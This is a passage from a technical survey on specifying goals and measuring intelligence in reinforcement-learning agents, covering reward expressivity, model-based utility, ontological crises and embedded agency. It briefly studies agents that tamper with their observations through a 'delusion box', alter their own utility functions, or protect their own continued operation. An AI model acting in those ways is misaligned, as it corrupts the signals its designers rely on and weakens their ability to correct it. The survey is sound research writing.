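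3. Use linear programming, a standard method for such problems, to find the rewards that give the acceptable policies the largest margin, ε, over the others. If ε can't be positive, no Markov reward expresses the task.

In the example, the acceptable policies have to tie, so k_L − k_R must equal h_L − h_R. Beating the policy that always uses the left arm requires ε to be at most h_R − h_L, and beating the policy that always uses the right arm requires ε to be at most k_L − k_R. These two limits are the same number with opposite signs, so ε can't be positive.

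The algorithm is fast because it needs to compare the acceptable policies only with those that differ from one of them in a single state. An environment with ten states and two actions has 1,024 policies that react to the current state, but if two are acceptable, the algorithm has to check at most 20 others. If the rewards have to come from a finite list, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

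Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. In another experiment, a Q-learning program in a small grid world learned an acceptable policy faster with rewards designed by the algorithm than with ordinary rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for a fire. As Abel and colleagues acknowledge, the designed rewards contained a lot of knowledge about the solution. So much of the credit for the faster learning belongs to whoever specified the acceptable policies.

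### One task, two sets of controls

The part of this work most relevant to G concerns a single task in two environments. Suppose the robot can be in the kitchen or the hall and has two commands, *one* and *two*. In the first building, *one* keeps it where it is and *two* moves it to the other room. In the second building, the effects are swapped. Alice's task is for the robot to send *one* in the kitchen and *two* in the hall.

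In the first building, a robot that follows this policy goes to the kitchen and stays there, so Alice can give it a reward of 1 for being in the kitchen and −1 for being in the hall. In the second building, the same policy takes the robot to the hall and keeps it there, so she has to swap the two rewards. If rewards depend only on the room, no single reward function works in both buildings. The algorithm can combine the requirements from several environments with the same states and actions, and it finds a shared reward function whenever one exists. Since one may not exist, Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice has to know precisely which environment Bob will be in.

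This conclusion depends on Alice defining the task by its commands. If she only wanted the robot to be in the kitchen, the same reward would work in both buildings, though the right commands would differ. She could also keep her original task if rewards could depend on the commands themselves, but Abel and colleagues suspect that other tasks would still cause problems. Alice has to choose between a goal about commands and a goal about places only when the controls change. She supplies G(ν) separately for each environment, and Bob's intelligence plays no part in interpreting it.

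### Seventeen ways of stating a goal

Researchers have invented many alternatives to Markov rewards. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms, including Markov rewards, in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a goal as a ranking of all the policies available in an environment. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. Four of the formalisms show how much the limits on which goals can be expressed vary.

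| Formalism | How it ranks policies | What it can't always express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | By expected total reward, with later rewards discounted | A sharp difference between no risk and a tiny risk |
| Linear temporal logic | By the probability that a statement about the whole history is true | A strict ranking of three policies when nothing is random |
| Limit average reward | By the long-run average reward per step | A preference about what happens only at the start |
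| Functions from trajectories to numbers | By the expected value of a number for the whole history | A wish for at least a 50% chance of success, with no preference above that |

The difference between the first two rows can matter for the robot. Suppose it passes the stairs once a minute and has a probability p of falling each time. The probability that *the robot never falls* is 1 if p is 0, but 0 if p is even slightly higher, because the robot is then certain to fall eventually. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each minute without a fall, with a discount factor of 0.99. The total is 100 if p is 0 and about 99 if p is 1 in 10,000. Discounted rewards can't produce a jump like the logical goal's drop from 1 to 0.

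The jump isn't always what an owner wants. With p at 1 in 10,000, the robot lasts about a week on average, yet it ranks no higher under the logical goal than a robot that lasts an hour. Subramani and colleagues found that five of the formalisms, including linear temporal logic and limit average reward, can each express a ranking that none of the other four can. Some other formalisms are more expressive than any of these five, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is practical to optimise in general. One of them may need a separate reward function for every combination of a state, an action and a next state, which comes to 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 functions for a building with 20 places and four actions. Their results cover environments with finitely many states and policies that depend only on the present state. Many of the results, but not all, also hold for policies with memory.

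In this framework, a formalism gives each environment a set of possible rankings. G is similar, but it assigns each environment just one ranking from its set, and expressivity doesn't determine which rankings from different environments belong together. A designer using the most expressive formalism available could still reward the charger in one building and the stairs in the other. A logical formula that uses the word *charger* could connect the two buildings, but only after somebody had labelled the charger in each.

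### Goals that refer to a learned model

An agent that learns about its surroundings could do this labelling itself. Hibbard proposed such an agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), mainly to solve a different problem, raised by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They had argued that an agent whose utility depends only on its observations will tamper with them if it can. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets the agent rewrite what it observes, for example to show itself the maximum reward forever.

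Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the state of the model. Let h be the agent's history of actions and observations, q the model it has learned from them, and z a possible sequence of the model's internal states. The utility of the history is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over all the sequences z. If the household robot has left the room and its model gives a probability of 0.9 that the person is still holding the cup, a utility of 1 for that outcome and 0 for any other gives u(h) = 0.9. The robot doesn't need to see the cup for the cup to matter.

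Hibbard illustrated this with a world that has three on-off variables. The agent can see two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. The hidden variable always takes the value that one of the visible ones had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching is always right. That visible variable usually follows a fixed rule but does the opposite 1% of the time. If the agent turns on a delusion box, it has to rely on predictions, and its accuracy falls to 99% and eventually towards 50%. It therefore leaves the box off. The argument depends on this randomness, since an agent in a fully predictable world could learn the rules and then stop looking. Hibbard shows the effect only in examples and doesn't prove that all agents of this type behave the same way.

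The designer writes the goal before the agent has learned anything, so the goal has to be a specification that the agent can later match to something in its model. It could be a description in words, a set of pictures or a person's name and address. Hibbard distinguishes three kinds of environment by how much the designer knows about them. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, they can write the utility function directly. If they know it partly, as with the physical world, they can expect it to contain people and chargers without knowing where they are. If they know nothing about it, they can't write a specification.

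For the robot, the specification might be *the place where the battery level rises*, which would match state 7 in the first building and state 12 in the second. The designer supplies the specification and a procedure for matching it to the model the robot learns. A robot that learns a poor model may match the wrong state, so interpreting the goal is partly a test of intelligence. The utility depends on the learned model and not directly on ν, so two identical robots with different experience of the same building could end up with different goals.

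The matching can also fail, for example if the building has no charger or has two. Hibbard says that an agent without a match may fail, or may keep learning to try to find one. He assumes that suitable matching procedures exist and leaves the details to research on recognising people and objects.

A match may also have to change as the world does. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard proposed an agent that bases its utility on how the people in its model would rate possible futures. It uses the values those people had when it started, so it can't raise its score by changing what they want. But people's values develop and new people are born, so Hibbard suggests redefining the utility function from time to time. He acknowledges that this is risky, because the proofs that agents won't alter their own utility functions assume that an alteration is an action the agent judges by its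 present utility, and an automatic redefinition isn't judged that way.

### When the model's terms change

An agent may also replace its whole model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, where its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case the old definition no longer applies. An agent like AIXI avoids this problem because its goal refers only to its reward signal, which stays the same whatever model it uses. But as de Blanc points out, that signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the designers care about.

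The proposed solution is to translate between models. Let U be a utility function on the states of the old model, and let φ map each state of the new model to a state of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the utility of its translation, so the new utility function is U∘φ. If a new state may correspond to several old ones, φ can assign a probability to each, and the new state's utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

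To find φ, the method uses a second translation, from the old model to the new one. It translates a new state into old terms, predicts the result of an action with the old model, and translates the prediction back. A good pair of translations gives almost the same prediction as the new model. The method makes the same comparison in the other direction, and for what the agent observes in each state. A computer search then adjusts both translations to minimize the total mismatch.

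In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells and has the goal of standing at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best result from ten searches was this translation:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Utility if the goal is the old right end | Utility if the goal is the old second cell |
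|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, which is the sensible result. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal and is less convincing. There the agent gets half credit for standing in the middle, although the designer never said a compromise was worth anything.

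With this method, a designer writes a utility function for one model, and an automatic procedure extends it to other models. This constructs G explicitly, and de Blanc suggests doing it before turning the agent on. The procedure would then interpret the goal, so an intelligence score wouldn't measure that interpretation.

De Blanc's method relies on an interface that both models share, so they must have the same action symbols and the same observation symbols. If the robot got a new camera, the models would have no common observations to compare, and de Blanc leaves that case open. The method also assumes that both models describe the same reality. Using it to transfer a goal from one building to another would be riskier, because a place in the second building could resemble the charger in how the robot reaches it and what it sees there but supply no power.

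### Targets without rewards

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* uses neither rewards nor a fixed line between agent and environment. It defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom even after a push. Billiard balls don't, because moving one of them slightly can change where they all come to rest.

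Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. This system is clearly divided into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on, unlike a tree, which also grows towards a limited set of mature forms. The robot is also easy to retarget, since changing a few bits in its memory could make it take the ball somewhere else, whereas no tiny change would make the ball roll to a different place by itself.

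The result depends on describing the basin correctly. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone changes the estimate while the program is running, the program corrects it. The program doesn't reach the square root of 2 from every starting number, although the essay says that the first estimate can be any number. It ends at minus the square root of 2 if it starts from −1, stays at 0 if it starts there, and produces larger and larger numbers if it starts from 30.

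Under this definition, nobody has to give the system a goal. An observer identifies the target by watching where the system goes, so the system doesn't have to interpret a goal. Critics object that the definition leaves out learning. A ball reaches the bottom of its own valley, but an intelligent agent can reach a target in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. They also point out that a metal bar with one hot end qualifies, because its temperature evens out from almost any starting point. The observer therefore has to decide which targets are interesting.

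One extension of the definition covers multiple environments. A task is an environment with a target set, and an object solves the task if putting it into that environment creates an optimizing system for that target. An object is more general if it solves more tasks, solves more varied tasks, and solves them faster and more robustly. This resembles the Legg–Hutter list of pairings, with target sets in place of rewards. The examiner supplies the pairings, and again nothing connects the targets in different environments.

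The extension also has no reward signal from which the object could learn which target applies. Suppose a robot can put a vase on any of 100 squares, but its memory contains the coordinates of only one. It solves only one of the 100 placement tasks. Someone could enter new coordinates for each task, but strictly, that would make the robot a different object. One possible solution is to attribute generality to an *agent schema*, a function that takes a goal and returns an object built to pursue it.

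Whether interpreting a goal counts depends on what the schema accepts as input. If it takes coordinates, a person has to find out where the charger is in each building, but if it takes the words *next to the charger*, the resulting robot has to do this. A schema could even be an engineering firm that builds a new machine for every goal. The firm would be very general, although each machine might do only one thing.

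The task itself could instead include instructions, such as a note on the kitchen table. Interpreting the note would then be part of the task. But the test subject may understand the note and not act on it. Most people could lock puppies in cages but wouldn't, so a test based only on their behaviour would underestimate what they can do.

The definition can also credit a system with work done by people in its environment, just as it can credit a policy with a translator's work. Accounting software and an accountant together reliably produce correct accounts, so the definition counts the software as solving the task. One possible remedy is to require the software to succeed however the person behaves.

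### Charging for the help an agent needs

In another proposal, agents have no goals of their own and receive no reward. An examiner chooses a goal and scores the agent's behaviour from 0 to 1. A weather vane, for example, scores highly on the goal of pointing into the wind. To find out what else an agent can do, the examiner may modify the agent or its environment, but success after a larger modification counts for less. In the practical version, the examiner writes a text file that the agent can read, and a larger file counts as a larger modification.

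Let B_g(m) be the best expected score the agent can get for goal g with a modification no larger than m. The overall score is

Σ v(g) × ∫ w(m) × B_g(m) dm,

where v(g) is the weight of each goal and w(m) is a weight that falls as modifications get larger. The integral runs from 0 to infinity. Suppose w(m) halves with every 100 bytes and has a total of 1. If a file of m bytes is the smallest that raises the agent's result by an amount Δ, the improvement adds Δ × 2^(−m/100) to the integral.

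For example, an examiner tests two robots on delivering a cup and watering a plant, weighting each goal 1/2. One robot, the cup carrier, has a built-in routine for delivering cups and accepts new programs. The other, the instruction follower, does nothing until someone writes it a request.

| Robot | Goal | Best results | Value of the integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup carrier | Cup | 1.0 with no file | 1.0 |
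| Cup carrier | Plant | 0.8 with 600 bytes | 0.8 × 2^(−6) = 0.0125 |
| Instruction follower | Cup | 0.9 with 20 bytes | 0.9 × 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.784 |
| Instruction follower | Plant | 0.9 with 20 bytes, 1.0 with 200 bytes | 0.784 + 0.1 × 2^(−2) ≈ 0.809 |

The cup carrier scores about 0.51 overall and the instruction follower about 0.80. If the weight halved with every 10 bytes instead, the ranking would reverse, with the cup carrier at about 0.50 and the instruction follower at about 0.23. With ten equally weighted goals and a cup routine that helps with only one of them, the cup carrier would fall to about 0.10 and the instruction follower would lead again. The examiner's choices of v and w can therefore decide the ranking, much as the choice of reference machine can in the Legg–Hutter formula.

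Modifying a robot is also similar to using a compiler to translate between reference machines. If c bytes are enough to turn one robot into another, and the sizes of successive modifications add up, the first robot's score is at least 2^(−c/100) times the second's. A blank computer that can load any software therefore gets some credit for everything that software could do, though only a little if the software is large.

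The examiner supplies the goals here, but the score partly measures how well an agent interprets them. A robot that already knows what a plant is and where people keep watering cans needs a shorter file than one that doesn't. Measuring this knowledge is an advantage over giving every agent a ready-made reward, which hides how much work went into specifying that reward. The score also depends on the language of the file, because twenty bytes of English are no use to a robot that understands only Finnish.

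A more serious problem is that the best file may not describe the goal at all. Suppose a robot has the four ready-made commands from the cup example but understands nothing, and turns each message into an arbitrary sequence of five commands. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 13 deliver the cup, so the chance that at least one of the 256 one-byte messages produces a successful sequence is about 96%. An examiner who found such a message would have to credit the robot with about 0.99 for the cup, well above the 0.78 credited to the robot that follows instructions.

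The examiner could prevent this by requiring the same message to work in many different kitchens. A lucky sequence of commands would fail if the cup were somewhere else, and a list of separate instructions for every kitchen would be too long to earn much credit. A short message such as *bring me the cup* could succeed only if the robot worked out for itself what the words required in each kitchen.

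## Agents that are computed by their environment

The household robot's computer is part of the kitchen. It shares a battery with the wheels, spilled tea can destroy its memory, and the owner can replace its program at any time. Most of the measures so far still score the program as if it ran outside the kitchen. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) proposed what they describe as the first formal measure of intelligence for agents that are computed by their environment. One of their reasons was practical: an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its memory or its computer.

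### From a limited program to one the environment runs

Orseau and Ring begin with a step-by-step form of the Legg–Hutter formula, in which the value of a policy is the expected reward at the next step plus the expected value of everything after it. They replace reward with a utility u between 0 and 1 and give each step t a weight γ_t, with the weights adding to 1.

They first limit the program's time and memory, as Russell and Subramanian had done. At each step, the program π_t may run for a fixed number of computing steps, and its code and notes must together fit into l bits. It sees only the latest observation. It outputs an action and also the program that will run at the next step, π_{t+1}. To remember where the cup was, the robot has to write this into π_{t+1}. If h is the history so far and h′ is the history with the new step added, the value is

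V(π_t, h) = Σ π_t(a_t, π_{t+1} | o_{t−1}) × Σ ρ(o_t | h, a_t) × [γ_t u(h′) + V(π_{t+1}, h′)].

The first sum runs over actions and next programs, and the second over observations. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each observation. Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of ρ as a universal mixture like ξ, but biased by everything relevant that people know about the world.

In the second stage, the environment can rewrite the robot's program. The robot proposes its next program, and the environment returns the one that will run. The two are usually the same, but they may differ if the owner has installed an update or the tea has reached the memory. Orseau and Ring temporarily drop the limits on time and memory and let an outside device with unlimited computing power run the code.

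Actions and observations are then no longer needed as separate items, because an environment that can read and write anything in the robot's memory can write the camera image there and read the motor commands from it. An agent of this kind can predict that people will give it better code or a new sensor. AIXI can't predict this even in principle, because nothing in its model can change AIXI itself.

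In the last stage, the environment also runs the program, much as in Bennett's later proposal. Proposing a program and installing it are now both things that happen in the environment, so Orseau and Ring merge them into one step:

V(π_1, …, π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1, …, π_{t−1}) × [γ_t u(π_1, …, π_t) + V(π_1, …, π_t)],

where the sum runs over π_t. The best agent is the initial program π_1 of at most l bits that has the highest V(π_1).

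There is no longer a time limit because the environment determines how much computing the program gets. The environment also determines how long later programs can be, since someone may fit the robot with a larger memory. Only the initial program still needs a length limit, l, because nothing is known about the environment before the first step and the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. In practice, l is the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that a finite environment would make even this limit unnecessary.

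Suppose a power cut may corrupt the robot's program on any night, and a corrupted program never works again. A plain program survives each night with probability 0.9 and earns a utility of 1 on each day that it works. A careful program makes backups, which raise its probability of surviving each night to 0.98 but take time, so it earns only 0.8 a day. If every day has the same weight, the two programs have the following values.

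| Initial program | V over 3 days | V over 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/3 ≈ 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Careful | 0.8 × (0.98 + 0.960 + 0.941)/3 ≈ 0.77 | 0.72 |

The plain program is better over three days and the careful one over ten, so the choice of weights decides the ranking.

### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the final formula with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three are. The agent's initial program is the starting pattern in a small square, and the cells around it may start in any state. The utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside the agent, its "heart", survives, and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial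 program is the one whose heart survives longest on average.

Suppose the heart is a two-by-two block of live cells. Each has three live neighbours, so all four survive. Every dead cell next to the block has at most two live neighbours, so no new cells appear. In an otherwise empty grid, the block would get the highest possible score forever without doing anything. If gliders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying an undefended block at each step, it lasts about 1,000 steps on average. A surrounding pattern that stopped nine gliders in ten would raise this to about 10,000.

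Orseau and Ring write that if l is large enough, the agent may need to learn about its environment in sophisticated ways to protect its heart. Whether it does depends on the gliders, so the same utility function can reward intelligence in one grid and only stability in another.

This agent has no list of actions. If it deflects a glider, it does so through the same rule that governs every other cell. It also gradually loses its boundary after the first step, as its cells affect their neighbours and the heart may drift out of the original square. From then on, π_t is the part of the grid that the utility function depends on. If utility depends on the total number of live cells, for example, that part is the entire grid, even though the designer could set only the cells in the original square.

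### Environments that single out a program

An environment that contains an agent's code can treat two agents differently even if they would always behave alike. Orseau and Ring use this to show that no agent does as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any program, there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 at every step and every other program a reward of 1. The agent couldn't get more reward there by changing its behaviour, but a copy of its program with one extra comment in the code would get the full reward.

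The result rules out a program that is best in every environment, but not one that is best on average. An environment that singles out a program has to include some description of it. If the shortest description takes 1,000 bits and ρ gives simpler environments more weight in the usual way, this environment has a weight of only about 2^(−1,000), up to a constant factor. But singling out every program whose code starts with 0110 takes far fewer bits, so arbitrary features of the code could still affect the average.

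### Predicting a universe from inside it

The formula can't give a value until someone supplies ρ. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, objects that ρ already describes the designers' beliefs about the environment, so the formula does little to explain how an agent inside a universe should form such beliefs. Soares calls that question the problem of naturalized induction.

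The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had formalised an easier version in 1964. An agent outside the environment sees a series of bits and gives a probability for each new one. Its score depends on how much probability it gave to the bits that appeared, summed over environments with weights like those in the Legg–Hutter formula. A similar test for an agent inside the environment would have to settle three matters:

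- Which environments to include. Almost no programs contain a given agent, and nobody has a good definition of what it means for a program to contain one. The set must also include the real universe, whose physics may turn out to be unlike anything people now expect.
- What counts as success. The agent might build new sensors, or change its surroundings to make them more predictable.
- How to weight the environments. Simple ones should count for more, but it isn't clear how to measure simplicity across all possible realities.

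Limiting an outside predictor's resources doesn't make it part of the world it predicts. Suppose a predictor considers eight possible worlds, each of which takes up to 1,000 computing steps per turn, and simulates them one after another. It may need 8,000 steps per turn, and any world that contains it needs at least as many. So none of the eight worlds can contain the predictor, and it assigns zero probability to its own existence. Soares concludes that an agent in the world has to reason about environments that it can't compute.

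### The game in which heat matters

Soares's second problem is how to score what an agent achieves from inside its environment. In the Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X opens the box and takes all ten, but working out how to do this requires reversing a hash, a code that is easy to compute but very hard to undo. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot.

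Soares says that whether a clever agent could manage X without overheating depends on its hardware. A program that already had the answer in its memory could do so.

| Program | Action | Heat | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize | P | Little | 1 |
| Reverses the hash by trial and error | X | Too much | 0 |
| Has the answer stored | X | Little | 10 |

The last two programs always send the same symbol in the same circumstances, so under the Legg–Hutter definition they are the same policy and have the same value in every environment in the sum. Orseau and Ring's formula can assign them different values because the environment runs both programs and the heat is part of its state.

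Giving the agent a heat sensor wouldn't solve the problem. The agent could learn that certain actions tend to accompany heat, but the heat comes from the computing behind an action, and a Legg–Hutter environment receives only the action. A designer could move the boundary between agent and environment so that each computing step counts as an action, but the agent would then be whatever chooses those steps, and choosing them also produces heat.

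Like Hibbard, Soares wants goals to refer to the world and not to the agent's observations. For a goal such as making diamond, this requires constructing the map G.

### No given function from actions to outcomes

An agent inside its environment also has trouble comparing its own options. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to images, so he can work out what each press would lead to and choose the best. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice is part of that world, and she will only ever make one. She has no function that maps each choice she could have made to its outcome.

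The difficulty arises even in a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose an agent knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays the amount the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y". It takes $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and $10 otherwise. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes $5. Let P be the statement that taking $5 would give it $5 and taking $10 would give it nothing.

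1. If P has a proof, the agent will find it and take $5.
2. The first half of P will then be true. The second half will be true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's system of logic can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P.
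5. P therefore has a proof, and the agent takes $5.

An agent that looked for the shortest proofs first would take $10 in this simple world, but it might still fail in one that was harder to predict. An agent that occasionally tries each action at random gets real evidence about the consequences, but this evidence can also mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an employer who can read its code. A random theft might benefit the agent because the employer can't foresee it, but the employer would see a settled policy of stealing in the code and wouldn't hire the agent.

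People have no such trouble with the two bills, and Demski and Garrabrant think human decision-making must involve something nobody yet understands. They also point out that such problems look easy from outside. Anyone who asks which agent would do best has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, as a Cartesian frame does, and this division is "most of the work".

They make a similar criticism of Orseau and Ring, whose definition relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and chooses a program to put into it. The designer has the function that Emmy lacks, since V gives a value for every initial program. Orseau and Ring partly accept this. They write that only the processes that define π_1, such as the programmers, exercise genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment.

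### Smaller changes to AIXI

Other researchers have kept actions and observations separate and changed only what AIXI believes about itself. Ordinary AIXI can't consider an environment that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that theoretical guarantees that assume the true environment is among those AIXI considers therefore don't apply in such an environment.

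In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that treats its own actions and observations as a single sequence to predict. They proved that if an adversary chooses the actions, joint AIXI can fail to learn an environment that only returns each action as a reward. Rescaling the probabilities so that they always add up to 1 fixes the problem for deterministic environments. A real agent would choose its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose the ones that cause the failure.

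Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, an agent that can consult the same imaginary oracle as its environments. The oracle answers questions about programs that themselves use the oracle, so the agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it would never overheat in Soares's game.

### Goals about which programs the universe runs

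In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to solve both of Soares's problems together. They define goals over computations instead of physical states, because different theories of physics describe the world in different terms. For a selfish agent, the relevant computations are runs of its own code. For an agent whose goal is to make diamond, they are simulations of the physics that defines diamond.

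Let Γ be the set of all the ways that a list of programs could turn out. Each element y of Γ specifies an output for every program. Let α be the subset of Γ that remains possible given everything the physical world reveals about those outputs. A goal is a loss function of the type

L: {(y, α) : y ∈ α ⊆ Γ} → ℝ.

The loss function assigns a number, which the agent should keep low, to each combination of what the programs output and which facts about those outputs the universe makes manifest. The set α contains the outputs consistent with the manifest facts. If there is one program, which can output 0 or 1, and it outputs 1, then α is {1} if the universe runs the program and {0, 1} if it doesn't.

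The bridge transform is a calculation that determines which programs the universe runs. A program counts as running to the extent that its output makes a physical difference. Suppose that the robot's gripper closes with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 1 and with probability 0.1 if it outputs 0. The distance between the two distributions is 0.8, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.8. The calculation requires real uncertainty about the program's output, which Kosoy and Appel represent with a set of probability distributions. With a single distribution, more or less every program would count as always running.

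The formalism also includes a score for intelligence, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from a baseline would do at least as well as the agent. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the score is 10 bits. Someone has to choose the baseline, the prior over hypotheses and the loss function. The formalism starts with fixed finite sets of actions and observations, so the complaint about ready-made actions still applies.

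Infra-Bayesian physicalism also restricts which goals an agent can have. The loss can never increase when the universe runs more computations, so the worst possible outcome is death for a selfish agent and the destruction of everything for any agent. People can easily imagine worse things. In a comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the formalism and acknowledged that every known way round it has strange philosophical consequences.

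### Interactivity and limited capacity

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) considers worlds like the Game of Life, in which every cell follows the same local rule and the whole grid can simulate any computer. An agent is a finite region with cells for its inputs, outputs and internal state. The agent is always smaller than its world, so its memory is limited without a separate constraint. An agent with 10 bits of internal state has 1,024 possible states, so if its input never changes, it must begin repeating itself within 1,024 steps.

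They propose that such an agent should seek interactivity, which needs no external reward. Over the next T steps, it is

I_T = K(future) − K(future | past),

where *past* and *future* are records of the agent's inputs and outputs. The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future record when given the past one. Interactivity is high when behaviour is complex but predictable from experience. The approximate values below are for 1,000 steps, with one bit of output per step and constant input.

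| Behaviour | K(future) | K(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | A few bits | A few bits | Near 0 |
| Random | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | Near 0 |
| Repeats a stored series of 1,000 random bits | 1,000 bits | A few bits | Nearly 1,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures a capacity to keep adapting, but they describe this thesis as speculative. The last row gives a reason to doubt it, since a music box with a long random tune never adapts to anything but still scores about as high as its memory allows.

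Their first theorem states that the maximum interactivity of an agent with capacity C lies between αC and C, apart from constants, where α is a fraction below 1. An agent with more capacity can therefore reach higher interactivity. The proof of the upper limit treats the whole record as something the agent generates, which is reasonable if the agent observes only its own actions. But in a world that repeats a million-bit signal, even a tiny agent that copies its input would have a record both complex and predictable.

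Because K is uncomputable, the experiments used prediction errors instead. A program predicts the agent's future behaviour, once with its parameters frozen and once while it keeps learning. Interactivity is the total squared error of the frozen version minus that of the learning version. A second theorem states that an agent seeking this kind of interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This follows largely from the definition, because a predictor that has stopped learning makes the same errors as the frozen one, so the difference is zero.

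In the experiments, there was no outside environment. The agent observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and planned ten steps ahead. Policies built from linear networks sustained their interactivity and produced slowly changing waves of actions. Standard nonlinear (ReLU) networks failed to sustain it, and their actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot. Training the deepest networks, which had four layers, through ten planned steps was like training a 40-layer network. Lewandowski and colleagues say that the resulting instability could partly explain why the nonlinear networks did badly. The experiments compare ways of learning under a particular objective, and they don't include a task that the agent has to work out how to do.

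### Bodies that the environment can change

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines an embodied agent as one whose sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment's state. An agent is sensitive to a state if that state changes how one of these parts works. For example, grease on the household robot's camera changes a sensor, and a worn wheel changes an actuator. An agent is mortal if it can enter a state where it can never act again and no one will reset it. Its integrity is its ability to avoid such states.

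Embodiment in this sense comes in degrees. Even an ordinary simulated agent has some, because rewards from the environment change its policy, but the environment usually can't change its learning method or its list of actions. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to let a simulated environment change more of the agent, such as blurring its vision as damage accumulates, removing actions when a joint breaks, and adding new ones when it picks up a tool. The last is relevant to ready-made actions because it makes the list of actions depend on what the agent has done, although the simulation's designer still decides which actions each tool adds.

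They argue that vulnerable, mortal agents need to keep their future options open, and so will learn models that work in unfamiliar situations and may come to care for others. Their paper sets out a framework and reports no new experiments. In one earlier study they cite, agents that could observe a partner's needs didn't help until the researchers made those needs part of the agents' own drives, which counts against the idea that a shared condition is enough to produce care.

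### What the designer still supplies

A ready-made list of actions leaves out the work of producing them, and running the agent inside the environment restores some of that work. A pattern in the Game of Life has no *grasp* symbol, so it can affect the rest of the grid only through the arrangement of its cells. But V(π_1) is a single total, so it rises as much when programmers write a good grasping routine into π_1 as when the robot develops the routine itself.

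The interface is still there, as part of ρ. For a household robot, ρ has to specify how bits in the robot's memory become currents in its motors, and what happens to those bits when the battery runs low. Legg and Hutter put this information about the body into the environment μ. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that people have very little insight into ρ.

In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, Leuenberger (2014) tried to fill this gap by starting with a universal prior and updating it on the agent's present state of mind. In the resulting formula, the weight a mind gives to another state of mind roughly halves with each extra bit needed to describe that state given the mind's present one. The length of that description depends on a reference machine, so the earlier problem returns. Leuenberger leaves the utility function undefined.

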